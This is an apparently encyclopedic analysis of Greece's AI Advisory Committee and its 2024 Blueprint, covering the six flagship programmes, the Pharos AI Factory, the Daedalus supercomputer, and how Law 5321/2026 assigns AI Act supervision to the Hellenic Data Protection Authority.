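# Greece's High-Level Advisory Committee on AI and its 2024 Blueprint

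## The Committee, its members and the status of its advice

The High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Committee) is a group of eleven experts, most of them academics, whom Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis chose in October 2023 to advise him on AI. Constantinos Daskalakis, a Greek computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chaired it. In November 2024 the Committee presented "A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation" (the Blueprint), roughly 150 pages of recommendations on business, education, regulation and the use of AI in government, headed by six "flagship programmes". The Blueprint has no legal force, and how much of it takes effect depends on ministers, parliament and, for much of the regulation, the European Union.

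### The founding decision

Prime Minister Mitsotakis gave the Committee its legal basis in decision Y4, which he signed on 16 January 2024. The Government Gazette, the state's official journal, published it the next day in issue B 280. The two-page decision is titled *Σύσταση, συγκρότηση και λειτουργία Συμβουλευτικής Επιτροπής για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Establishment, composition and operation of an Advisory Committee for Artificial Intelligence"). It does not use the words "High-Level", which come from the name on the Blueprint's cover.

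The Committee's general purpose has two halves. It is to help the Prime Minister prepare the country to use AI as a tool of public policy, and to help him deal with the consequences of the technology while safeguarding human rights and freedoms. Its specific tasks are to:

- track trends in AI and map the problems they bring, so that policy priorities emerge;
- identify the fields where Greece has a competitive advantage and could lead international debate;
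- suggest how public bodies and companies can combine ethical and regulatory rules with innovation;
- promote national positions in the European debate on AI rules;
- make proposals on all these matters, on protection against inequality and other risks, and on guidelines for a long-term national strategy.

The European task is directed at Brussels and the other member states, while the rest is advice to one man. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) words the task more softly, as contributing national positions, in its catalogue entry *High Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under either wording the timing was poor, because the EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, five months after decision Y4 and five months before the Blueprint. By the time the Committee reported, the remaining European questions were how Greece would apply the Act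 and whether the EU would amend it.

The chair convenes the Committee and sets its agenda, though the Prime Minister may also convene it. Members receive no pay or compensation, and meetings cost the state nothing. Outside experts and officials, including people from EU institutions, may attend as observers without a vote. Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, the government's Special Secretary for Long-Term Planning, assists the Committee. The Committee reports to the Prime Minister at intervals it chooses, or whenever he asks. The Prime Minister's decision does not oblige the government to publish the advice, reply to it or act on it.

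An outside consultant may also provide technical and operational support, again at no cost to the state. Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge on the credits page of *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* that Accenture Greece, the local arm of the consulting firm, provided this support free of charge. The Committee also drew on Accenture's reports on generative AI and cites an Accenture data science centre as evidence of Greece's appeal to investors. Accenture sells AI projects, so it has an obvious interest in a report urging businesses and ministries to take up more of them, and the credits do not specify what its staff contributed. None of this proves that the firm steered a recommendation, but a small paid secretariat would have avoided the question.

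### When the Committee began

Accounts of the Committee give different starting dates because it began work in October 2023 but had no legal basis until January 2024. The Prime Minister's office announced it on 19 October 2023, in a statement that Greek Reporter carried with the biographies of all eleven members. Subcommittees met weekly from late October. On 8 December, the University of Southern California described one member as "recently appointed" in Bernard (2023), *Greek Prime Minister Appoints Marshall Professor to AI Advisory Committee*. Decision Y4, which gave the Committee its legal basis, followed more than five weeks later.

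The project's end date is clearer. On 18 November 2024 Mitsotakis told a conference in Athens that the report was "more or less ready" and that he expected it within a week, according to the Prime Minister of Greece's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis' discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos*. The members presented it to him on Monday 25 November, a date inferred from Protothema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* (2024), which appeared the next morning. The project had taken thirteen months.

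### The members

Mitsotakis named these eleven people in decision Y4:

| Member | Field | Main post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Constantinos Daskalakis (chair) | Theory of computation, game theory, machine learning | Professor, MIT |
| Kimon Drakopoulos | Data science and operations | Associate professor, University of Southern California |
| Vangelis Karkaletsis | Knowledge representation, information extraction | Institute of Informatics and Telecommunications, "Demokritos" research centre |
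| Vasso Kindi | Philosophy of science | Professor, University of Athens |
| George Pagoulatos | European politics and economics | Greece's ambassador to the OECD |
| Fereniki Panagopoulou | Constitutional law, data protection, bioethics | Assistant professor, Panteion University |
| Ioannis Pittas | Computer vision, autonomous systems | Professor, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki |
| Timos Sellis | Data science | Director, Archimedes research unit |
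| Andreas Stavropoulos | Venture capital | Partner, Threshold Ventures |
| John Tasioulas | Ethics and legal philosophy | Professor, University of Oxford |
| Charalampos Tsekeris | Sociology of the internet, AI ethics | Vice president, National Bioethics and Technoethics Committee |

Five of the eleven members work in computing or data science. Two are philosophers, and another is a constitutional lawyer who had spent eight years as a legal auditor at the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA), Greece's privacy regulator. Several members had close ties to the state they were advising. Pagoulatos was a serving ambassador, Stavropoulos sat on the board of the state's privatisation fund, and Drakopoulos had advised the Prime Minister during the Covid-19 pandemic. These ties probably helped the Committee get access to ministries, but they also make the Blueprint less independent than the list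 of foreign universities suggests.

Pittas was a member only from November 2023 to April 2024. The English edition of the Blueprint prints these dates after his presidency of an international doctoral academy, so they seem to belong to that post, but the Greek edition, by Δασκαλάκης, Δρακόπουλος and colleagues, gives them as the dates of his membership. The other ten members completed the work, although the English edition still credits him as an author. The Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides was not a member. The committee he chaired for Mitsotakis was the 2020 one on long-term economic growth, the subject of The Business Standard's *Greece names Nobel economics laureate to seek growth areas*.

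### How the Committee worked

The Committee split into four subcommittees, which covered business and start-ups; schools, universities and research; regulation; and the state's use of AI. The Blueprint's four main chapters follow the same division. There were thirty other contributors, and the members read earlier studies of AI in Greece, OECD material and other countries' strategies.

Interviews supplied much of the rest. Daskalakis and colleagues report talks with:

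- more than 20 government and state officials;
- more than 15 representatives of different parts of the Greek government, on their use of AI and their data;
- more than 30 start-up founders and representatives of the largest companies in Greece;
- more than 10 researchers and other people in education;
- more than 10 international experts and foreign officials;
- executives of AI companies, whose number they do not give.

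That makes at least 85 people if nobody was in more than one group, though the two groups of Greek officials may well overlap. The Committee also held more than 20 meetings with representatives of other European governments, ran a small survey of start-ups and organised two workshops with large Greek companies.

The consultation was a respectable size for a first national plan, but it was weighted heavily towards officials and business people, who made up at least 65 of the 85 people consulted. Trade unions, patients' groups, consumer bodies and ordinary citizens have no category of their own, yet one of the Committee's guiding principles is that the governance of AI should reflect the views of everyone with a stake in it, including citizens. People who would be subject to automated decisions about benefits or medical care had no visible way to contribute to the advice.

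Some of the evidence also came from organisations with ties to Committee members. One of the studies reviewed was by "Demokritos", where Karkaletsis worked, and the National Centre for Social Research, where Tsekeris worked. Endeavor Greece, a network for entrepreneurs of which Stavropoulos is vice chairman, helped to set up the company workshops. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a country with few AI specialists. They would matter less if readers could trace each recommendation to its evidence, but the account of how the Committee combined its findings is a single short paragraph, which mentions a check against national priorities and international benchmarks but doesn't explain how the members settled disagreements.

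### Whether the Committee still meets

Decision Y4 sets no end date, so the Committee did not lapse when it delivered the Blueprint. Daskalakis was still its chairman in July 2025, according to *'Greeks at AI': PM Mitsotakis discusses AI uses in public admin*, a report by the Greek state news agency ANA-MPA on a public conversation between Daskalakis and Mitsotakis. Protothema's *Mitsotakis* (2025) dates the conversation to 18 July.

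Two Greek articles published on 20 September 2026 describe Daskalakis's chairmanship as over. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης*, on the business site Sofokleousin.gr, calls him the "former chair", and Zachioti (2026), in *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ): Ο κίνδυνος να χάσει ο άνθρωπος τον έλεγχο*, on HuffPost Greece, writes that he had served as chair. If these descriptions are right, his chairmanship ended at some point in the preceding fourteen months. The government does not appear to have announced a dissolution or a successor. Most likely, the Committee has stopped meeting but the decision that created it is still in force.

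### Advice, strategy and law

The Blueprint is non-binding advice, so a minister may adopt a proposal, change it or take no action. A government strategy carries more weight because ministers have chosen it and answer for it politically, even though no court will enforce it. Law creates duties that regulators and courts can enforce against companies and public bodies.

The most important law in this field is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to the harm a system could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who receives a public benefit, carry the heaviest duties. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The main duty for chatbots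 and deepfakes is to tell people that AI is involved, while most everyday software, such as spam filters, faces few or no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Member states must name the national authorities, set penalties within the Act's limits and provide for a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers test new systems under a regulator's supervision. Greece did this in Law 5321/2026. Twelve days before that law appeared in the Gazette, the EU had amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Artificial intelligence* page lists beside the original. Its stated aim is to simplify how the rules take effect, and it also changes EU regulations on civil aviation and machinery. It grew out of a European Commission proposal of November 2025, which centred on postponing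 the duties on high-risk systems.

The Committee therefore could not offer Greece lighter rules than the rest of the EU. Prime Minister Mitsotakis accepted this a week before he received the Blueprint. In his conversation with Stavropoulos, he described the Act as a broad boundary and asked what opportunities remained inside it, naming sandboxes and the treatment of anonymous data.

The Committee blurred the line between advice and strategy. Under decision Y4, its job was to draw up guidelines for a future national strategy. In the Blueprint, however, Daskalakis and colleagues say the Prime Minister established the Committee "to outline a national AI strategy", and in places they write of "our AI strategy" as if it already existed. The Greek edition goes further and makes shaping the strategy the Committee's main aim. Elsewhere they are more careful, and they call the strategy "proposed"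 and "recommend" that the government rally around the flagship programmes. The government's foresight website more accurately presents the High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024) as a "study" with proposals.

The OECD's policy catalogue lists the Blueprint under its Greek title, *Σχέδιο για τη μετάβαση της Ελλάδας στην εποχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, as an "Action plan/roadmap" and marks it as not evaluated. The category carries no legal or political weight. Governments supply at least some of the catalogue's information, since Greece's national contact point added the entry on the Committee. The lack of an evaluation is more useful to know than the category, because it leaves outsiders to work out for themselves which proposals the government took up.

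Ministers have since spoken of an AI strategy as the government's own. On 16 July 2026 Mitsotakis said that his government remained committed to applying and updating the national AI strategy, as Euro2day's *Μητσοτάκης* reported from an Endeavor Greece event in Athens. On 24 November the deputy prime minister, Kostis Hatzidakis, set out four priorities for AI and a goal of training every civil servant within four years, according to iefimerida.gr's *Χατζηδάκης* (2026). These commitments are government policy, which the Blueprint never was. In November 2024 Mitsotakis had spoken of implementing "many" of the Committee's suggestions, which left him free to set others aside, and said the challenge would be to find the proper governance for doing so.

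## The national strategy and its six flagship programmes

The Blueprint's strategy rests on the idea that a country that starts late in AI can still get ahead in a few fields if it holds good data about them. The Committee calls this "leapfrogging potential" and proposes six flagship programmes to realise it. By late 2026 Greece had an EU-funded "AI Factory" for start-ups and researchers, and a new supercomputer to go with it. However, the leapfrogging argument is weaker than these results suggest, and the decision to build the supercomputer predates the Committee.

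### The leapfrogging argument

Daskalakis and colleagues make the argument in their introduction and in the text of the first flagship programme. It has five steps:

1. Greece came late to AI, and other countries lead it in innovation, market share and skilled people.
2. The largest technology companies build the strongest general-purpose systems, which take vast amounts of data and computing power.
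3. Data from one field, such as shipping or health care, can make these systems more accurate in that field, so whoever holds data that rivals lack has an edge there.
4. Greece has such data or could collect it.
5. Greece should therefore organise its public data, widen access to it and concentrate on fields where it has an advantage or a pressing need.

Greece is behind in AI companies and investment, but less so in talent. The Committee cites the fact that 11% of the European researchers who gave talks at NeurIPS 2019, the field's leading conference, were of Greek origin. That figure was five years old when the Blueprint appeared, and it counts researchers by origin rather than by where they worked. Many Greek graduates leave after their first degree, so other countries employ much of the talent Greece trains.

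Large companies clearly led in general-purpose models in 2024 and still do in 2026. Field-specific data probably still confers an advantage, but a narrower one than the Committee described. Developers usually specialise a general model by continuing its training on examples from the field (fine-tuning) or by letting it look up records while it works. Fine-tuning adds less as general models improve, because better models already have more of the knowledge the extra examples would add. A model trained on most published maritime law, for example, gains little from a Greek collection of the same texts. But even the strongest general model lacks unpublished records, such as last night's readings from a fire sensor on Evia or a patient's scans from a hospital in Patras. The advantage now comes mostly from controlling access to such records, and much less from training Greek specialist models.

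Daskalakis told a German-Hellenic Chamber of Industry and Commerce event in June 2026 that modern AI systems can transfer knowledge from data-rich fields to fields where information is scarce, according to Naftemporiki's *MIT's Daskalakis urges Greece to move beyond digitization and embrace AI*. If he is right, a competitor with little shipping data can make up part of the shortfall with knowledge from other fields.

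The plan also contradicts itself, because data gives Greece an edge only if rivals lack it, yet the Committee wants Greece to promote open data and back open-source AI. Once a dataset is public, a laboratory in California can use it as easily as a start-up in Athens. As a partial answer, Daskalakis and colleagues propose making access depend on research investment in Greece or on pilot projects that benefit the public there. Data with such conditions is no longer open, so the government would have to choose between open and conditional access for each dataset.

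Some of the data that the Committee has in mind comes from Greece's geography, such as records of fires and floods and readings from sensors spread across thousands of islands. Other countries would struggle to copy Greece's border and sea data, but Spain, Portugal and Italy have plenty of wildfire data of their own. The rest would come from areas where Greece is behind. It has yet to digitise many of its health records, so it could collect them in a form that suits AI from the start and avoid the cost of fitting in with old systems. Countries that skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones made a similar jump, but a medical model, unlike a phone network, needs years of past cases. A hospital that starts keeping clean records in 2026 will not have a decade of them until 2036. Specialists must also label much of the data before a model can learn from it, which the Committee accepts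 is slow and expensive.

The Committee recommends concentrating on a few fields but doesn't settle on a short list. Its introduction names seven priority fields: culture, shipping, tourism, agriculture, energy, climate and defence. The list for regulatory sandboxes adds migration and border control. The business chapter offers six candidates for the AI Factory, of which the government should pick two or three, and these include biotechnology but neither shipping nor tourism. Yet the Blueprint's best commercial evidence comes from shipping, where a Greek company, Signal Group, has more than half of the world market for its kind of AI shipping software. Shipping may have been left out because of the criteria for choosing fields, which are national interest, potential for AI, the number of citizens who benefit and fit with existing efforts. These don't include whether Greek data is better than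 anyone else's.

Tourism is a doubtful priority for a different reason. Although it is one of the fields that make Greece distinctive, AI may help it less than other sectors. According to a Google study that the Committee cites, AI is expected to raise productivity in Greek tourism by 1% a year, against 1.5% in business services, finance, public administration, education and health care.

### The start-up survey

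The Committee tested some of these ideas on 21 start-ups that it considered leading AI companies, either based in Greece or founded by Greeks abroad. Many work in more than one region: 17 have operations in Greece, 14 in the Americas, 11 elsewhere in Europe and 6 in Asia and the Pacific. At least four of the 21 therefore rated conditions in Greece without operating there.

The start-ups scored seven conditions, once for Greece and once internationally. Skilled AI talent came top in both cases, with an average of 3.7 internationally and 2.5 in Greece. The other six conditions averaged between 2.6 and 3.5 internationally, and between 1.4 and 1.9 in Greece. They were:

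- supportive government policies;
- partnerships with industry groups;
- academic collaborations;
- access to country-specific datasets;
- funding and grants;
- computing resources.

Greece scored lower on all seven. The chart has no stated scale, and it is unclear what the scores measure. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude from them that talent is the most "critical" factor, which suggests that the scores measure importance, but they also describe the other Greek scores as "below average", which suggests quality. A low Greek score for computing could mean that computing is scarce, if the scores measure quality, or that start-ups care less about it when they operate in Greece, if they measure importance.

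Twenty-one answers are also too few to support fine distinctions. If individual scores typically varied by about one point, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way, nearly the whole range of the six lower Greek scores. The 1.2-point gap on talent is harder to dismiss as chance. Selection is a bigger problem than sample size, because the Committee heard from successful companies but not from founders who failed or who considered Greece and went elsewhere.

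The result on talent is still believable, because the large companies that the Committee interviewed also put skilled people first. But it fits poorly with a strategy built on data. Access to country-specific datasets scored below talent both in Greece and internationally, so the survey supports training and keeping people more strongly than it supports cataloguing public records.

### The six programmes

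The Committee asks the government to put these projects first:

1. Make Greece a model nation in collecting and governing data, with new units in government to coordinate data and AI strategy.
2. Establish an AI Center of Excellence for research and graduate teaching.
3. Build a central online platform for AI education.
4. Develop AI "ecosystems", starting with an AI Factory that would serve as a start-up hub.
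5. Create a data space for Greek language and culture.
6. Launch a global forum on AI ethics, with an observatory for the democratic process.

The chapter that presents the programmes gives no costs, deadlines or responsible ministers. Without these, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for delivering the programmes, and the government can easily present existing projects as results.

### The AI Center of Excellence

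The Committee proposes the Center, a new graduate school and research institute, to give Greek scientists a reason to stay in Greece or return. It would offer programmes in AI, ethics, philosophy and the social sciences, as well as courses for executives. A special law would protect its independence. Its funding would come from a large endowment and from public, European, industry and philanthropic sources, and it might partner with a well-known foreign university.

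The Committee also wants the Center to advise the government on national priorities, help bring AI into schools, retrain workers and design a scholarship scheme, funded jointly by universities and industry, for master's and doctoral students. A new institute that tried to do all this at once would struggle to do first-rate research.

The proposal also fits poorly with Greece's existing research institutions. The Center would draw leading researchers from Greek universities, which the same chapter describes as fragmented and in need of consolidation. Greece already has an AI research centre, Archimedes, where Daskalakis is chief scientist and his fellow Committee member Timos Sellis is director, but the proposal does not mention it. The government would have to decide whether to expand Archimedes or build a second institution. Expansion looks cheaper and quicker, though the Committee's case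 for legal independence and an endowment would apply to either.

In June 2026, nineteen months after the Blueprint, its lead author, Daskalakis, still saw more to do in research and the public use of data, the subjects of its first two programmes. At the German-Hellenic Chamber, he praised Greece's progress in digitising services but said that it still needed targeted policies and substantial investment to build a research community that could compete globally, Naftemporiki reports. He also called for a new generation of "smart" public services, in which data and AI help agencies coordinate with one another.

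### The education platform

Greek students' access to good teaching materials on AI depends on money and on where they live. The Committee proposes a single online platform where teams from universities and industry would publish courses. Reviewers would check the quality, and the state would subsidise access for students and other groups. Teachers could choose material that suited their classes, and adults could use the platform for professional training. It would also host AI competitions with shared data and tools.

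Schools would need this material if the government adopted the Committee's three-level curriculum. All pupils would learn basic concepts, how to use AI tools and what ethical questions the tools raise. Those with more interest would go on to programming and machine learning, and the most advanced would study the mathematics behind AI.

The platform's weak point is that it would pay authors according to how much people used their material, which would reward popular introductory courses over specialised ones and measure attention instead of learning. A course on AI for ship engineers might have a few hundred users and still be worth more to the economy than another introductory course on chatbots. Fixed fees for commissioned courses would avoid this. The government now has a reason to settle the matter, because its November 2026 goal of training every civil servant within four years will require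 courses on a large scale.

### The AI Factory "Pharos" and the Daedalus supercomputer

An AI Factory, in EU usage, is a support centre built around a publicly funded supercomputer. The Committee wanted Greece to bid for one because most advanced AI is developed by private companies, which cluster where they can find talent, money and computing power. The Greek centre would give start-ups low-cost computing, pooled data, office space and access to sandboxes and safe harbours. The wider programme would add better-organised tax and visa incentives, and a campaign to persuade Amazon, Google and Microsoft to open research centres in Greece.

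On 12 December 2024, 17 days after the Committee presented the Blueprint, the Ministry of Digital Governance and its partners announced that the EU had approved Greece's "Pharos" as one of its first seven AI Factories. Athena Research Center's *One of the first seven AI Factories in the EU* (2024) describes Pharos as a flagship project of the Committee's plan. But officials can hardly have written an application and had it approved in 17 days, so the bid must have been well advanced when the Committee recommended making one. The Committee probably helped to shape the bid through people involved in both, since the "Demokritos" research centre, the Athena Research Center and the Special Secretariat that assisted the Committee are all partners in Pharos.

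Pharos has a budget of €30 million. Half comes from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the body through which the EU buys and runs supercomputers, and half from national funds. The project was due to start in March 2025 and last 36 months. GRNET, the state company that runs Greece's research computing, leads five partners, and seven more organisations contribute. The budget averages about €10 million a year for 13 organisations, which is enough for training, advice and pilot projects but far too little to build a model that rivals those of the large companies.

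Its three fields are health, Greek language and culture, and sustainable development. These are almost the same three the Committee had suggested for the AI Factory, and they again leave out shipping.

The computing power is to come from Daedalus, a supercomputer in Lavrio, south-east of Athens. EuroHPC JU's *The way is open to building a EuroHPC world-class supercomputer in Greece* (2022) announced in November 2022 that EuroHPC and GRNET had signed the hosting agreement, eleven months before Mitsotakis named the Committee. The machine's planned capacity then grew, while its timetable slipped. The 2022 plan was for more than 30 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). In a March 2024 presentation, Koziris (2024) gave a target of more than 60 petaflops and a start in the last quarter of 2025. According to Naftemporiki, by the time GRNET signed the supply contract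 with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the target was 89 petaflops and a place among the world's top 20 supercomputers, with completion expected in a year.

Daedalus fell a little short of that and arrived about a year behind the 2024 timetable. In March 2026 it was still in final assembly in the Czech Republic, according to Protothema's *Greek supercomputer "Daedalus"*. In June it entered the TOP500, the main world ranking of supercomputers, in 31st place, according to EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026). It did better on energy efficiency, ranking 23rd, according to GRNET's *DAEDALUS Among the World's Leading Supercomputers* (2026). Mitsotakis inaugurated it on 19 October. Universities and companies are to get access in stages from December 2026, according to Amprazis's *«ΔΑΙΔΑΛΟΣ»* (2026), on the technology site Techmaniacs. The article gives a measured speed of 85.69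 petaflops and a total budget of €58.9 million.

The delay affects Pharos more than Daedalus. On its original schedule, 21 of Pharos's 36 months will have passed by the time the first users log in. Pharos could offer training and advice in the meantime, and its plan allows for work with other European supercomputers, but its main attraction for start-ups will be available for only about 15 months unless the EU and Greece extend the funding. In June 2026 Dimitris Papastergiou, the minister for digital governance and AI, still said that Pharos would become an open hub for AI, according to iefimerida.gr.

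Start-ups will also have to compete with other scientific work for time on Daedalus, which Amprazis describes as a general-purpose computer. EU computing centres usually hold occasional calls, vet applicants at length and give free time to a few. The Committee foresaw this access problem and proposed partial subsidies for many more companies, on terms they could plan around. GRNET should adopt this model from the first allocations, because a start-up with a few months of cash cannot wait for the next call.

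The government now justifies these investments mainly by the need for independence. Mitsotakis said at the inauguration that without them Greece would be exposed to those who could restrict its access to technology, according to Newpost.gr's *Μητσοτάκης στα εγκαίνια του υπερυπολογιστή «Δαίδαλου»* (2026). In September his minister had gone further and promised that Greece would be "digitally sovereign" in AI by 2030, according to Ζαφειροπούλου's *Παπαστεργίου στη ΔΕΘ* (2026). Daedalus provides only part of that independence. It reduces Greek researchers' reliance on foreign cloud services, but an American company built it around chips from Nvidia, which is also American.

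Greece plans to add more computing capacity. Papastergiou has called Daedalus "only the beginning" and spoken of new GRNET facilities in Kozani, in northern Greece, according to BusinessNews.gr's *Δ. Παπαστεργίου* (2026). China Economic Net's *Greece joins European AI Gigafactories initiative* (2026) reports that Greece has also transferred €350 million from its EU recovery funds to EuroHPC, nearly twelve times the budget of Pharos, to take part in a European plan for much larger "AI Gigafactories". The start-ups in the Committee's survey asked for cheaper computing but put talent first, and more computing capacity will not by itself keep graduates in Greece.

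### The Greek language and culture data space

AI companies train their language models largely on text from the internet, where English dominates. As a result, Daskalakis and colleagues write, the leading models of 2024 handled Greek much worse than English, and the knowledge and norms in their answers came mostly from non-Greek sources. The proposed "Greek Data Space" would collect good Greek texts and cultural material, settle the copyright and licensing terms, and make the collection available to developers for adapting existing models or training new ones.

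The complaint about accuracy needs to be tested on current models, because the flagship text gives no measurements and general models have improved a great deal since 2024. Those improvements do less to resolve the complaint about sources. A model can write faultless Greek and still explain Greek history or family law from an American point of view, and better fluency may make this harder to notice.

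The Committee treats this programme's aim of preserving the Greek language as the same as leapfrogging, but the two are different. To preserve the language, Greece should want every large AI company to use the collection, since most Greeks will use those companies' products, but to give Greek developers a commercial advantage, it should keep the best material from those companies. Preservation is the stronger case because the market for Greek-language AI is small, and a public collection that improved all the major models would reach far more people than a national chatbot.

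By late 2026 Pharos had taken up part of this work. Its plan includes links with LLMs4EU and ALT-EDIC4EU, two European projects on language technology. E-Radio.gr's *Η ελληνική ΑΙ που φιλοδοξεί να μάθει αργκό* (2026) reported in October that Pharos was laying the groundwork for Greek language models but had no finished chatbot. This order makes sense if the groundwork includes licences from publishers, broadcasters and museums. Without them, developers would have much the same public text that the large companies already have.

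### The ethics forum and the observatory

The last programme would make Greece a meeting place for the world's debate on AI ethics. The forum would produce courses, lectures and podcasts for the public, hold a high-level international meeting every year, and use the observatory to track how AI affects democracy around the world.

The Committee argues that Greece should host the forum because of its philosophical heritage, above all Plato and Aristotle. It cites a paper on AI ethics and Aristotle by Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who is a member of the Committee. This heritage gives Greece no special knowledge of how AI affects elections, though it may draw people to a conference in Athens. The forum would earn its authority through the quality of its work and its independence from the host government, and the proposal offers little on either.

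The observatory is the more useful half and the harder to build. To track AI's influence on democracy, it would need researchers in many countries, agreed measures of problems such as fabricated videos and automated propaganda, and data that social media companies rarely share. The Committee specifies none of these. The observatory would also have to report on Greece itself, which is a reason not to house it in a ministry.

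The AI Observatory in Law 5321/2026 should count as the body the Committee described only if it monitors elections and public debate, in other countries as well as in Greece, and not merely because it has a similar name. Statistics on how Greek companies and ministries use AI would be valuable, but they would serve a different purpose.

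## Who should supervise AI and coordinate its use in government

The Blueprint proposes a new National AI Supervisory Authority (NAIA) to check whether AI systems comply with the law, a Chief AI Strategy Officer to plan the state's own use of AI, and a Data and AI Office to carry out the plans. Greece has since chosen a different arrangement, in which Law 5321/2026 gives most of the supervision to the existing privacy regulator, the HDPA, while a Special Secretariat in the Ministry of Digital Governance handles much of the rest.

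Supervision needs to be separate from planning and delivery because the Greek state is a large user of AI. The tax authority uses predictive software to find evasion, and the government's website, gov.gr, has an AI assistant that answers questions about public services. Officials whose careers depend on launching such systems should not decide whether the systems are lawful. One body could more easily handle both planning and delivery, though it would need authority over every ministry and a staff of engineers.

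### The proposed AI authority

In Proposal 5.1, Daskalakis and colleagues called for NAIA to be running within a year, by November 2025. Its members would come from several disciplines, have no conflicts of interest and be independent of politicians. They would supervise AI systems, advise lawmakers and oversee the creation of regulatory sandboxes.

They would also have to balance human rights against innovation, and a stronger market against fair competition. A regulator that must both encourage and police AI companies has a reason to be lenient with them. Rules on members' conflicts of interest would not remove that pressure, because it comes from the mandate.

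The Committee adds that the EU AI Act requires such an authority, which is only partly right. The Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess whether AI systems comply. Governments may give both jobs to existing bodies.

Under the proposal, existing regulators would keep their powers to decide cases and impose sanctions. The Committee names the HDPA, the Ombudsman, the communications privacy authority, the broadcasting council and the council that oversees public-sector hiring. NAIA would only give opinions in their fields. This would have avoided a dispute over powers that the constitution protects, but it would also have limited NAIA to advising on many of the cases that affect people most. The proposal does not specify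 whether NAIA could impose fines.

### A wider role for the privacy regulator

Proposal 5.2 would turn the HDPA into a "Data Protection and Access to Information Authority", which would protect personal data and uphold the public's right to information. The Committee is concerned that organisations, including AI companies, use privacy as a pretext for withholding important data. An authority that applied both sets of rules would be well placed to reject false privacy claims. Germany already has a federal commissioner responsible for both.

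The legal argument for the change is weaker. The Committee relies on Article 85 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information but does not require them to put one authority in charge of both.

Greece does not appear to have taken up this proposal. The new law gives the HDPA a much bigger job than before, but the five new roles listed in its press release, *Hellenic DPA takes a leading role in implementing the EU AI Act in Greece*, all concern the EU AI Act.

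### How Law 5321/2026 came about

The EU AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Greek government put its bill online for consultation on 21 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The consultation closed on 6 July. Parliament then passed the bill, and the law appeared in the Gazette on 20 July, 29 days after the bill went online.

Carassava, in *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law*, still counts Greece among the first EU countries to complete such a framework, so many other governments were presumably later. NAIA would not have met the deadline either if it had taken the full year the Committee allowed. But the delay mattered, because the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (the HDPA's press release mistakenly gives 2026). Greece had no national authority responsible for enforcing them for more than 17 months, and the EU timetable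 allowed for only the first six months of that gap.

The Economic and Social Committee (OKE), the official body through which employers, workers and other groups comment on bills, complained about the short consultation. Its founding law gives it at least 30 days, or 15 in extremely urgent cases, but it had 14, and the government did not explain the urgency. The OKE also objected that the bill mixed AI with unrelated matters. Of the bill's 42 articles, 25 applied the EU AI Act, and most of the others covered subjects such as the land registry and the registration of births and marriages.

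### Who does what under the law

The law divides the work as follows:

- The HDPA is the main market surveillance authority. It enforces the bans, the transparency duties and the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It also receives complaints and is Greece's contact point for the European Commission and for regulators in other countries.
- The Hellenic Telecommunications and Post Commission (EETT) is the notifying authority.
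- The AI Coordination and Expertise Centre, which EETT runs, trains and advises the other authorities. Under the bill it would also help to draw up codes of conduct and guide small companies.
- Product regulators supervise AI that forms part of goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices.

The authorities can issue warnings, reprimands, compliance orders and fines, according to PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* (2026). They name the offender when they publish a decision, and can charge the offender for the cost of the investigation. Public bodies can face penalties too. Anyone challenging a decision must go to the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court. The OKE questioned this, because under Greek law many similar disputes go to the administrative courts of appeal.

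### The arguments over choosing the HDPA

Carassava reports that Papastergiou, the digital governance minister, told Parliament the aim was "innovation with regulation". This is an argument for clear rules, but it does not explain the choice of regulator.

The OKE made a fuller case for using existing bodies. A new authority would start without experience, staff, premises or secure funding, when the EU's deadlines were already pressing. The constitution protects the HDPA's independence, and the HDPA has years of experience with automated decisions under the GDPR. Between 2018 and 2025 it received about 10,000 complaints and other reports and issued about 7,000 decisions. The EU has made a similar choice for its own institutions by having the European Data Protection Supervisor oversee their use of AI.

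According to the OKE, Spain, Cyprus and Poland have concentrated AI supervision in one specialised body, much as the Committee proposed, while Germany, France and the Netherlands spread it over several existing regulators. The OKE puts Greece in a mixed group with Portugal, Malta, Croatia and Czechia, where one coordinating authority works with specialists in each sector.

The OKE nevertheless had serious doubts about the HDPA, mainly over its expertise. The HDPA knows how to judge threats to privacy and other rights, but it has never inspected factories, tested products or ordered recalls, and it is short of data scientists and engineers. The bill provided for staff transfers from elsewhere in the public sector, which are unlikely to produce many people who can examine a machine-learning model. This is a strong objection to the law but a weak argument for NAIA, which would have had to recruit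 from the same small pool of specialists.

The OKE also objected to the HDPA's mixed roles. For some high-risk systems that the police, migration or asylum authorities plan to use, the HDPA must assess compliance before the system goes into service and supervise it afterwards. It would be awkward for the HDPA to impose penalties over a system it had approved. However, the EU AI Act gives the market surveillance authority both roles, so Greece could not hand the approvals to a private assessor. The OKE's alternative, a separate unit within the HDPA, is more realistic.

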